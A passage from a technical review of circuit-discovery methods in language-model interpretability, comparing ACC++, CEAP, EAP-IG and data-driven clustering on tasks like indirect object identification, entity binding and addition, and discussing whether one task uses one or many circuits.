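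Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their simplified supernode diagrams explain. The diagrams often leave out necessary but unremarkable features, such as one for "this is a math problem", so a diagram can be accurate about each step it includes without being a faithful circuit.

### The fixed attention patterns

In the acronym example, the attribution graph shows what information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt but not why the attention heads attended to that word. "National" has little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, but their interventions can't confirm this because they also hold the attention weights fixed.

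The gap would be serious for IOI. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the repeated "John" makes later heads attend less to that name. A graph that holds attention fixed could show the model copying "Mary", but not why those heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to fill this gap. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, an existing method, builds a replacement for the attention layers too. ACC++, the paper's own method, identifies why each head in the original model attends where it does.

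### Tracing why a head attends

Let x_d be the residual stream at the position that is attending and x_s the residual stream at the position it attends to. Before the softmax, the attention score is x_d · Ω x_s, where the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate channels, each with a strength σ_k, a direction u_k for the attending side and a direction v_k for the other side:

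score = Σ_k σ_k · (x_d · u_k) · (v_k · x_s)

The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score splits exactly into one contribution for each pair of a component and a channel. Franco and colleagues call each contribution a signal.

ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, measured with integrated gradients. It then removes them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5/d, where d is the number of positions the head can attend to, or 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly.

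Suppose a head at the final "to", the 14th token, gives "Mary" a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. The weight on "Mary" is 0.61 and the threshold is 2.5/14, or 0.18. Three signals contribute 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to the score. Removing the first lowers the weight to 0.26, and removing the second as well lowers it to 0.11. This is below the threshold, so the search stops and these two signals become edges in the circuit.

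ACC++ finds the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then does the same for each head it reaches, moving back towards the input. It needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt, so it doesn't require prompts of matching length. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for an earlier version of the method.

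The method explains attention, which attribution graphs don't, but unlike them it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Its basic test is also narrower than a test of faithfulness, because removing the signals has to change only one head's attention, not the model's answer. However, Franco and colleagues found that removing selected signals often affected performance on IOI, while removing random signals had much weaker effects.

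A language model wrote a short description of each signal from the passages where it was strongest. A second model judged whether the description fitted each of 20 strong examples and 20 random ones. It accepted the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description can pass this test and still be vague, because it only has to do better than chance.

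### Families of circuits for one task

Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. The prompts covered 15 wordings and both orders of the names, ABBA and BABA. To compare two circuits, they listed the edges in each, together with the channel each edge uses, and calculated the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (number of shared items) / (number of items in either circuit)

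If two circuits have 150 items each and share 100 of them, they have 200 distinct items between them and a distance of 0.5. A clustering algorithm then merged the closest circuits into families.

GPT-2 small had two families, one for each order of the names, with no clear subgroups for wording. Pythia-160M had more families, which were smaller and matched differences in wording. The result for GPT-2 small supports the decision by Haklay and colleagues to treat the two orders as separate datasets, although they did so for a different reason. The threshold depends on length, which varies with wording, so it might explain some of the pattern in Pythia-160M. It can't explain all of it, because the same rule produced no such pattern in GPT-2 small.

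Each family has a representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The representative is a circuit that ACC++ found for a real prompt, whereas an average over the family could combine edges that never occur together. It also keeps that prompt's token positions. However, it may include quirks of that prompt, and it doesn't show how much the rest of the family varies.

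The two representatives for GPT-2 small share many signals but differ at head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the answer to the output. The BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly", and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". The passages the label is based on include the "2" in "col2" and in the protein name "IRS-2".

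In the ABBA example, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so this cue would pick the wrong person. Its signals have more general labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". A language model wrote both labels, and the second hardly explains how the head finds "Justin". The signals themselves are firmer evidence of a difference, because the inputs to head 9 at the final token have a negative cosine similarity between the two circuits.

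Franco and colleagues also compared IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits clustered first by template and then by language, so languages shared heads but partly used different signals. Willison's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes an Anthropic result that places more emphasis on what languages share. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same prompt in three languages. The two findings are compatible because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they could miss differences in the signals that direct it.

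### The CEAP score

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also finds that circuits depend on the template, but it uses scores for ordinary edges instead of attention signals. Its scoring method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), is a correction to EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the counterfactual to the original in K steps. Let a_k be the activation on an edge after k steps and g_k the gradient of the metric at that point. For an activation with a single entry, the scores are

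EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP = g_0·(a_1 − a_0) + g_1·(a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1}·(a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even though equal steps in the input can change the activation by unequal amounts. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. The table adapts a counterexample from the paper, with three steps and two edges whose effects on the metric add together.

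| Edge | Changes in activation | Gradients | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of A's movement happens while it has no effect on the metric. EAP-IG still counts that movement and wrongly ranks A above B. The paper proves that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects add up in this way. In a real model the effects also interact, and CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, but they were more stable. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts from one dataset, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

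### One thousand prompts, one thousand circuits

The researchers then took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups.

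The pattern was less clear elsewhere. For Greater-Than, where the templates seem to differ only in the tens digit of the start year, most circuits formed a smooth continuum. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph, did not reach the target average faithfulness of between 0.8 and 1.2. The comparison there therefore uses circuits that don't fully account for the behaviour.

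The paper argues from these results that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. People can express a task in endless templates, and if each template can activate a different circuit, no sample of prompts will reveal them all. Editing a known circuit would then be an unreliable way to change a model's behaviour on new wordings.

One pair of agreement prompts illustrates the risk. For each prompt, the table shows the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones for the full model, the circuit found on that prompt, and the circuit found on the other prompt.

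| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The first prompt's circuit favours the wrong verb form when it is used on the second prompt. The paper emphasises this failure, but the second prompt's circuit works fairly well on the first. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, which gives a Jaccard index of only 0.126. Two random sets of those sizes would share about a tenth as many edges.

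### Whether templates can share a core

Circuits that vary between templates may still share a core, a set of edges that every circuit for the task contains. A task with endless templates may also have only a few circuits. The agreement prompts came from 15 pairs of templates but formed two groups, and the 30 combinations of wording and name order in IOI formed two families in GPT-2 small. A short list of circuits could cover the task if new templates kept falling into existing groups, but the paper's pessimism would be justified if every few templates added a new group. Researchers could test this by adding templates until the number of groups levels off or clearly fails to.

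Circuits also overlapped considerably in the paper's experiments on models of Python code. The two tasks were to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark and to choose what follows "else" or "elif". In two ordinary models, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 to 0.42, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of the same size. Two equally large circuits with an index of 0.37 share about 54% of their edges.

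However, circuits can overlap in every pair without sharing a core. For example, three circuits with the edges {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} have no edge common to all three. A direct test would count how many templates use each edge, much as Li and Subramani counted how many examples use each unit.

A real core could also serve other tasks. The researchers tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping this would force them to use one circuit for every template. As the number of nonzero weights fell, overlap between templates rose, but overlap between the two tasks rose too. Some of the shared edges may therefore serve many tasks.

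The size of the core that the circuits share also depends on whether we count heads or the signals they receive. Head 9 in layer 9 belongs to both IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, so a core made of heads includes it. But it receives different signals in each circuit, so a core made of signals would be smaller. The evidence undermines the common assumption that averaging over enough templates recovers the one circuit a model uses for a task, but it doesn't settle whether the separate circuits have an important part in common.

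### Checking a circuit on its own prompt

Even a claim about one prompt is hard to check using only that prompt. For one agreement prompt, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but the gap grew to about 80 with more edges.

This happens partly because faithfulness is a ratio. Suppose switching from the counterfactual to the original changes the full model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The circuit's faithfulness is then 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. A small circuit can also match the full model on one prompt by coincidence. To limit the effect of such coincidences, the researchers judged a circuit of a given size by the worst score at that size or any larger one. Testing a circuit on several related prompts would be more informative, but it requires knowing which prompts should share the circuit.

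### Comparing circuits without matching positions

A graph for one prompt shows exactly where each step happens, but it supports no general claim until someone compares it with graphs for other prompts. That comparison again requires aligning token positions across prompts. If each name is one token, the indirect object is the fifth token in "Then, Jack and Kelly" (counting the comma) and the second in "While Justin and Daniel". Edges at these two positions would not match by position even if they had the same function.

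Franco and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving positions out when they measure the distance between circuits. Two circuits count as identical if the same heads use the same channels, wherever in the prompt this happens. The CEAP comparison also uses a graph with one copy of each edge for the whole prompt. Like pooled methods, both comparisons ignore position, but they do so only after the circuits have been found, so scores from different prompts never cancel.

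Ameisen and colleagues lose information about positions in another way when they look for connections that hold across prompts. They start from the virtual weight V_ij between features i and j, which measures how strongly i feeds j through the residual stream and is the same for every prompt. Many large virtual weights are meaningless because they link features that are never active together, so the researchers rescale them:

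adjusted weight = V_ij · (average of a_i·a_j) / (average of a_j)

If two features are never active on the same token, the first average is zero and the connection disappears. On 10,000 addition problems, keeping only features active on at least ten of them gave a readable map of how the model adds small numbers. But virtual weights cover only influence within one token position, so this summary leaves out the connections that attention makes between tokens, which the graphs for single prompts include.

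A comparison could keep those connections if it matched tokens by role. The attention from "to" to "Kelly" would then correspond to the attention from "to" to "Justin", because both names are indirect objects. These roles are the same labels a schema provides, so they are just as hard to define for text without a common structure.

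## Grouping examples before averaging their scores

Averaging scores over examples assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way, and aligning their token positions doesn't guarantee this. The circuits for single prompts already cast doubt on this assumption within a few fixed templates, and it is even less likely to hold for varied data. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested what happens when the assumption is false and proposed grouping examples before averaging, so that each group gets its own circuit.

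### One circuit for two tasks

They began by mixing tasks that a model seems to solve in different ways. In one mixture, half the prompts are additions such as "10 + 50 =", and the other half test entity binding, the ability to track which things belong together. In one prompt, the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C. The prompt ends with "Box D contains the", and the model should continue with "medicine".

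Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to score the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5%. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from each task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task, which is evidence that the model solves the two tasks differently. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) similarly reports little overlap and poor transfer between circuits for arithmetic and linguistic tasks.

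The mixed circuit does both tasks about as well as the separate circuits do, or better. Of its edges, 55% appear only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. So it is mostly a combination of the two circuits rather than a new circuit that serves both tasks.

All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges (15% plus 28%), yet it matches that circuit's score of 0.92. So more than half of the addition circuit's edges must be unnecessary, at least when the entity-binding edges are present.

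### Why a high score can hide a mixture

The edges for entity binding usually do no harm on an addition prompt, and faithfulness has no penalty for unneeded edges. A circuit with two separate mechanisms can therefore score as well as one with a single mechanism.

Averaging the scores doesn't remove either mechanism. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 on addition and 0 on entity binding, and another edge has the opposite scores. Both average 0.4 in an even mixture, so they still outrank an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt, and the search keeps both if the circuit has room for them.

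An uneven mixture can also work. Rai and colleagues also mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which GPT-2 small continues a repeated list of names. When IOI made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful. A mechanism that only a few examples use could still be left out of the circuit, as in the earlier cases of diluted scores.

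Real patches gave a similar result on the same two tasks, so errors in the gradient estimates can't fully explain it. The circuit from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion, while the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.15 on IOI.

But not every mixture produces a circuit that can do both tasks. With plain EAP, the mixture of addition and entity binding gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, even though 46% of its edges came only from the entity-binding circuit. A circuit can evidently include many of a task's edges and still fail at the task, so counting edges is weaker evidence of a mixture than testing the circuit on both tasks.

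### Variants of the same task

A single task may contain several mechanisms. This is a more practical concern than mixing different tasks, such as addition and questions about boxes, which few researchers would do knowingly. To look for such mechanisms, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants add people or objects, some change the wording or word order, and others change the vocabulary, for example by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

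They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across three models. For each pair, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the other variant's circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of the same 200 test prompts and measured how much one circuit's score differed between them. They used the 95th percentile of these differences, which was typically about 0.06.

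| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In one set of variants, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one of them. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to name the eighth object, the circuit for that position scores 0.93 but the circuit for the first position scores only 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results put that score at 0.80.)

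Transfer succeeds in the other direction. The circuit for the eighth position scores 1.22 on questions about the first object, higher than both the full model and the first position's own circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

A simpler possibility is that one search produced a better circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive IOI prompts, such as "John was given a drink by", scores 0.52 on those prompts, while the circuit found on BABA prompts scores 0.85 on the same passive prompts. The passive circuit also scores lower than the BABA circuit on BABA prompts, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer. But a circuit that scores poorly even on the prompts it was found on is weak evidence about whether the model has a separate mechanism for them.

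The prompts used to find a circuit also affect which edges it contains. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's data had a Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for two random sets of edges. The noise threshold doesn't cover this variation, because it is computed by resampling only the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, since a weak circuit on one side can't easily explain both failures. Three of them compare names with letters in IOI, one in each model. A fourth compares IOI prompts about three people with prompts that have an extra sentence, and the remaining three involve questions about the eighth object.

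Even in these pairs, the borrowed circuits score between 0.39 and 0.96. In one marginal failure, the circuit for the eighth position scores 0.92 on questions about the fourth object, compared with 0.98 for the fourth position's own circuit. Circuits borrowed between addition and entity binding score much lower, at −0.17 and 0.12. The circuits in the seven pairs may therefore be versions of one mechanism that share many parts, rather than unrelated ways of doing the task.

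### Clustering examples by their scores

Data-driven circuit discovery (DCD) adds a grouping step to the usual search. The groups could come from any method, including a person reading the prompts. Rai and colleagues tested an automatic version called DCD-Cluster, which assumes that examples with the same important edges rely on similar mechanisms:

1. Score every edge separately on each example with EAP-IG.
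2. For each example, mark the smallest set of top edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Marked edges become 1 and all others become 0.
3. Reduce each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the examples differ most.
4. Group the examples with k-means, the algorithm Marks and colleagues used on part of their raw text.
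5. Run the ordinary circuit search on each group.

Suppose an example has four edges with scores of 6, −3.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The absolute scores add up to 10. The top two edges account for 95% of this total and the top three for 99.5%, so the example becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). This step prevents a few high scores from dominating the comparison, but it discards signs. An edge that supports the right answer in one example and opposes it in another gets a 1 in both. Results without this step were similar, so losing the signs may not matter much here.

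K-means also requires choosing how many groups to form. For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose the number with the gap statistic, which favors an extra group only if it tightens the clusters more than it would for random points.

### What the clusters separate

DCD-Cluster separated the tasks perfectly in mixtures from all three models. In GPT-2 small, it formed four clusters of IOI prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. Each cluster's circuit worked on its own task and scored close to zero on almost all examples of the other. When Rai and colleagues split the data at random into groups of the same sizes, each circuit worked on both tasks.

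However, separating tasks is an easy test. An addition problem looks nothing like a sentence about two people in a shop, so sorting prompts by their words would probably also succeed. Comparing these groups with groups based on wording would show more clearly what the attribution scores contribute.

Within a task, the variants share more words, and the gap statistic typically chose ten groups when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore supplied the true number of variants, though not which variant each example belonged to. The random splits used the same number, so the comparison is fair, but someone with unlabelled data would not know how many variants there were.

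With that help, the clusters largely separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs that fail in both directions. All of the IOI examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with an expected 50% for random groups. The difference was smaller for the circuits. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth they did so less clearly. Random splits produced this pattern in two of the seven.

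For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster's circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random splits. The method therefore helps most when the variants differ most. This seriously limits its use on varied text, where nobody knows in advance whether the differences are large enough.

Prompts can also form clear clusters when the transfer test shows no difference between their circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 199 of 200 sequence-completion prompts with the shortest repeated pattern formed their own cluster, yet circuits for this variant transferred to the longer patterns and vice versa. The model may use somewhat different edges for these prompts without needing a different circuit, so a cluster is only a reason to test for a separate mechanism. Rai and colleagues likewise treat their clusters as hypotheses.

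A researcher who starts with too many clusters can test each cluster's circuit on the other clusters, then merge those whose circuits work on each other's examples. Each cluster would still have to be large enough to give a reliable circuit, and splitting 600 examples into ten clusters leaves only about 60 in each. There is also no established way to decide which circuit applies to a new prompt.

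### Prompts of different lengths

DCD-Cluster gives each edge one score per prompt, however many tokens the prompt contains, because it can only cluster prompts whose lists of scores have the same length. Rai and colleagues don't explain how they combine scores across token positions, but their code builds on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which adapts EAP to a language model that isn't a transformer, describes the usual procedure as summing over positions and then averaging over examples. DCD-Cluster presumably does the same.

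Each prompt must still have the same number of tokens as its counterfactual. For entity binding, the counterfactual changes only the letter of the box in the final question. For addition, the counterfactual is another addition of the same length. Different prompts can then be in the same cluster without being aligned with each other.

If the scores are sums over positions, the clusters can reflect which edges matter but not at which positions. Suppose a head copies the first object in one prompt and the eighth in another, and the same edges are important in both. The two prompts then have the same list of ones and zeros, so DCD-Cluster could not distinguish them. But it did isolate many questions about the first and eighth objects, which suggests that these questions use partly different edges as well as different positions.

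Positive and negative scores can also cancel before clustering begins. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this with EAP-IG in five models and found that summing over token positions removed 7–13% of the total absolute score. Keeping the positions separate hardly changed how similar the paper's sets of prompts looked. But the comparison covered only five token positions, and longer prompts offer more chances for scores to cancel.

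Length might affect the clusters more directly. A longer prompt may have more edges that each contribute a little at some token, so it could need more edges to reach 99% of the total. Its list would then contain more ones, which might lead k-means to group prompts by length. In the entity-binding data, clusters followed the number of objects only loosely, so length was not the only influence.

To recover positions, one could group the examples first and then use a dataset schema and PEAP within each group. This would suit data in which each group has a regular structure. But the clusters may not match the groups that need separate schemas. Haklay and colleagues had to separate ABBA and BABA prompts because their spans come in a different order. DCD-Cluster roughly separated these orders in GPT-2 small but put them in the same cluster in the two larger models, so prompts can apparently share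 a mechanism and still need separate schemas.

### Consistency and specificity

If a dataset mixes mechanisms, the circuits for its individual examples should have less in common. Li and Subramani call their measure of this overlap consistency. If Cᵢ is the set of units in the circuit for example i, and S is the set of units that appear in at least half of the circuits, then

consistency = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

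Suppose 600 examples use units a and b, and another 400 use c and d. Only a and b appear in at least half of the circuits, so S leaves out the second mechanism. The share is 1 for the first 600 examples and 0 for the other 400, which gives a consistency of 0.6. Sorting the examples into these two groups would raise consistency to 1 in each.

If DCD-Cluster's clusters separate mechanisms, consistency should rise more within them than within random groups of the same size. A test of this would need new examples, because the clustering selects for examples with similar edges.

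High consistency doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms. Heads and MLPs scored high on this measure, but many of them matter in almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components, including 14 MLPs, that appear in the circuits for all six of their tasks. Two mechanisms that both depend on these MLPs would look more alike than they are.

Specificity, the other property measured, was far higher for neurons than for heads and MLPs. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, while the gap for heads and MLPs was close to zero. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit, however, left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

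The small gap for heads and MLPs doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that circuits for addition and entity binding don't transfer, because the experiments test different things. Li and Subramani remove a circuit from the model, whereas Rai and colleagues remove everything else. If an entity-binding circuit contains MLPs that addition also needs, removing it will damage addition. The same circuit can still fail at addition on its own because it lacks other parts that addition needs. The studies also differ in their units, which matters because two tasks can use the same heads and MLPs but different connections between them.

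A greater worry for DCD-Cluster is that its clusters may depend on the scoring method. Circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Clusters would be more credible if they appeared with both methods.

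### Several circuits for the same prompts

Differences between examples may not explain low overlap between circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that do the same task on the same prompts. They mainly studied sheaves, which are circuits that must work with every other edge set to zero.

Their search learns which edges to keep. After it finds one sheaf, a second search adds a penalty for reusing that sheaf's edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the two searches produced sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

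The penalty is designed to reduce overlap, but Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times without it, changing only the random starting point. The sheaves had 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. They conclude that a task has many valid circuits and that researchers should stop looking for a single one. They argue from theory that many different sets of edges can produce nearly the same total, because a model's output adds up many small contributions.

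Still, the 20 shared edges are more overlap than chance would produce, since twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. In the runs with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every sheaf, and those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues cut this core to three edges, and it still gave 86.7%. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head works against the right answer, because it lowers the logits of names it attends to. The three edges supply nothing to its query or key, so it presumably attends about equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, a shortcut the full model may not use.

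They argue that even these three edges are not essential, because the search found an accurate sheaf without them when it handled ABBA and BABA prompts separately, though it failed to do so on ordinary IOI data. That result is hard to interpret because the answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts, so a circuit could answer every prompt of one type by favouring one place in the sentence.

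Such shortcuts are possible because accuracy requires only that one name outrank the other. Chen and colleagues found more agreement between circuits when they used a stricter criterion with another method, Edge Pruning. The lowest Jaccard index between any two IOI circuits was 0.34 when Edge Pruning had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, compared with 0.064 when it was trained only on the right answer. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from using too loose a criterion.

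The low overlap between task variants could have a similar cause. Chen and colleagues found that plain EAP selects different edges when only the names in IOI prompts change, which should not affect the mechanism. Three of the seven clearest pairs in the variant experiment replace names with letters, which is not a much larger change. These three pairs have Jaccard indices of 0.30 to 0.39, below the 0.58 for two halves of one variant's data, but that baseline doesn't include a change of vocabulary.

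Failed transfer is better evidence than low overlap, but some failures could also occur because the model has several valid circuits. Suppose it has two circuits, P and Q, which both work on names, but only Q works on letters. A search on names might return P, which would fail on letters even though Q works on both. This explanation is less convincing for addition and entity binding, where the transferred circuits hardly work at all.

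One could test this by finding the smallest circuit that is faithful to both variants and comparing it with the smallest circuit for each. If the joint circuit is barely larger than the separate ones, the variants can share a mechanism, and the transfer failed because of which route the search happened to select. If the joint circuit is nearly as large as the two separate circuits combined, the variants probably need different mechanisms. The mixed circuits from Rai and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because their size was fixed at 5% of the edges, which was large enough to contain both mechanisms.
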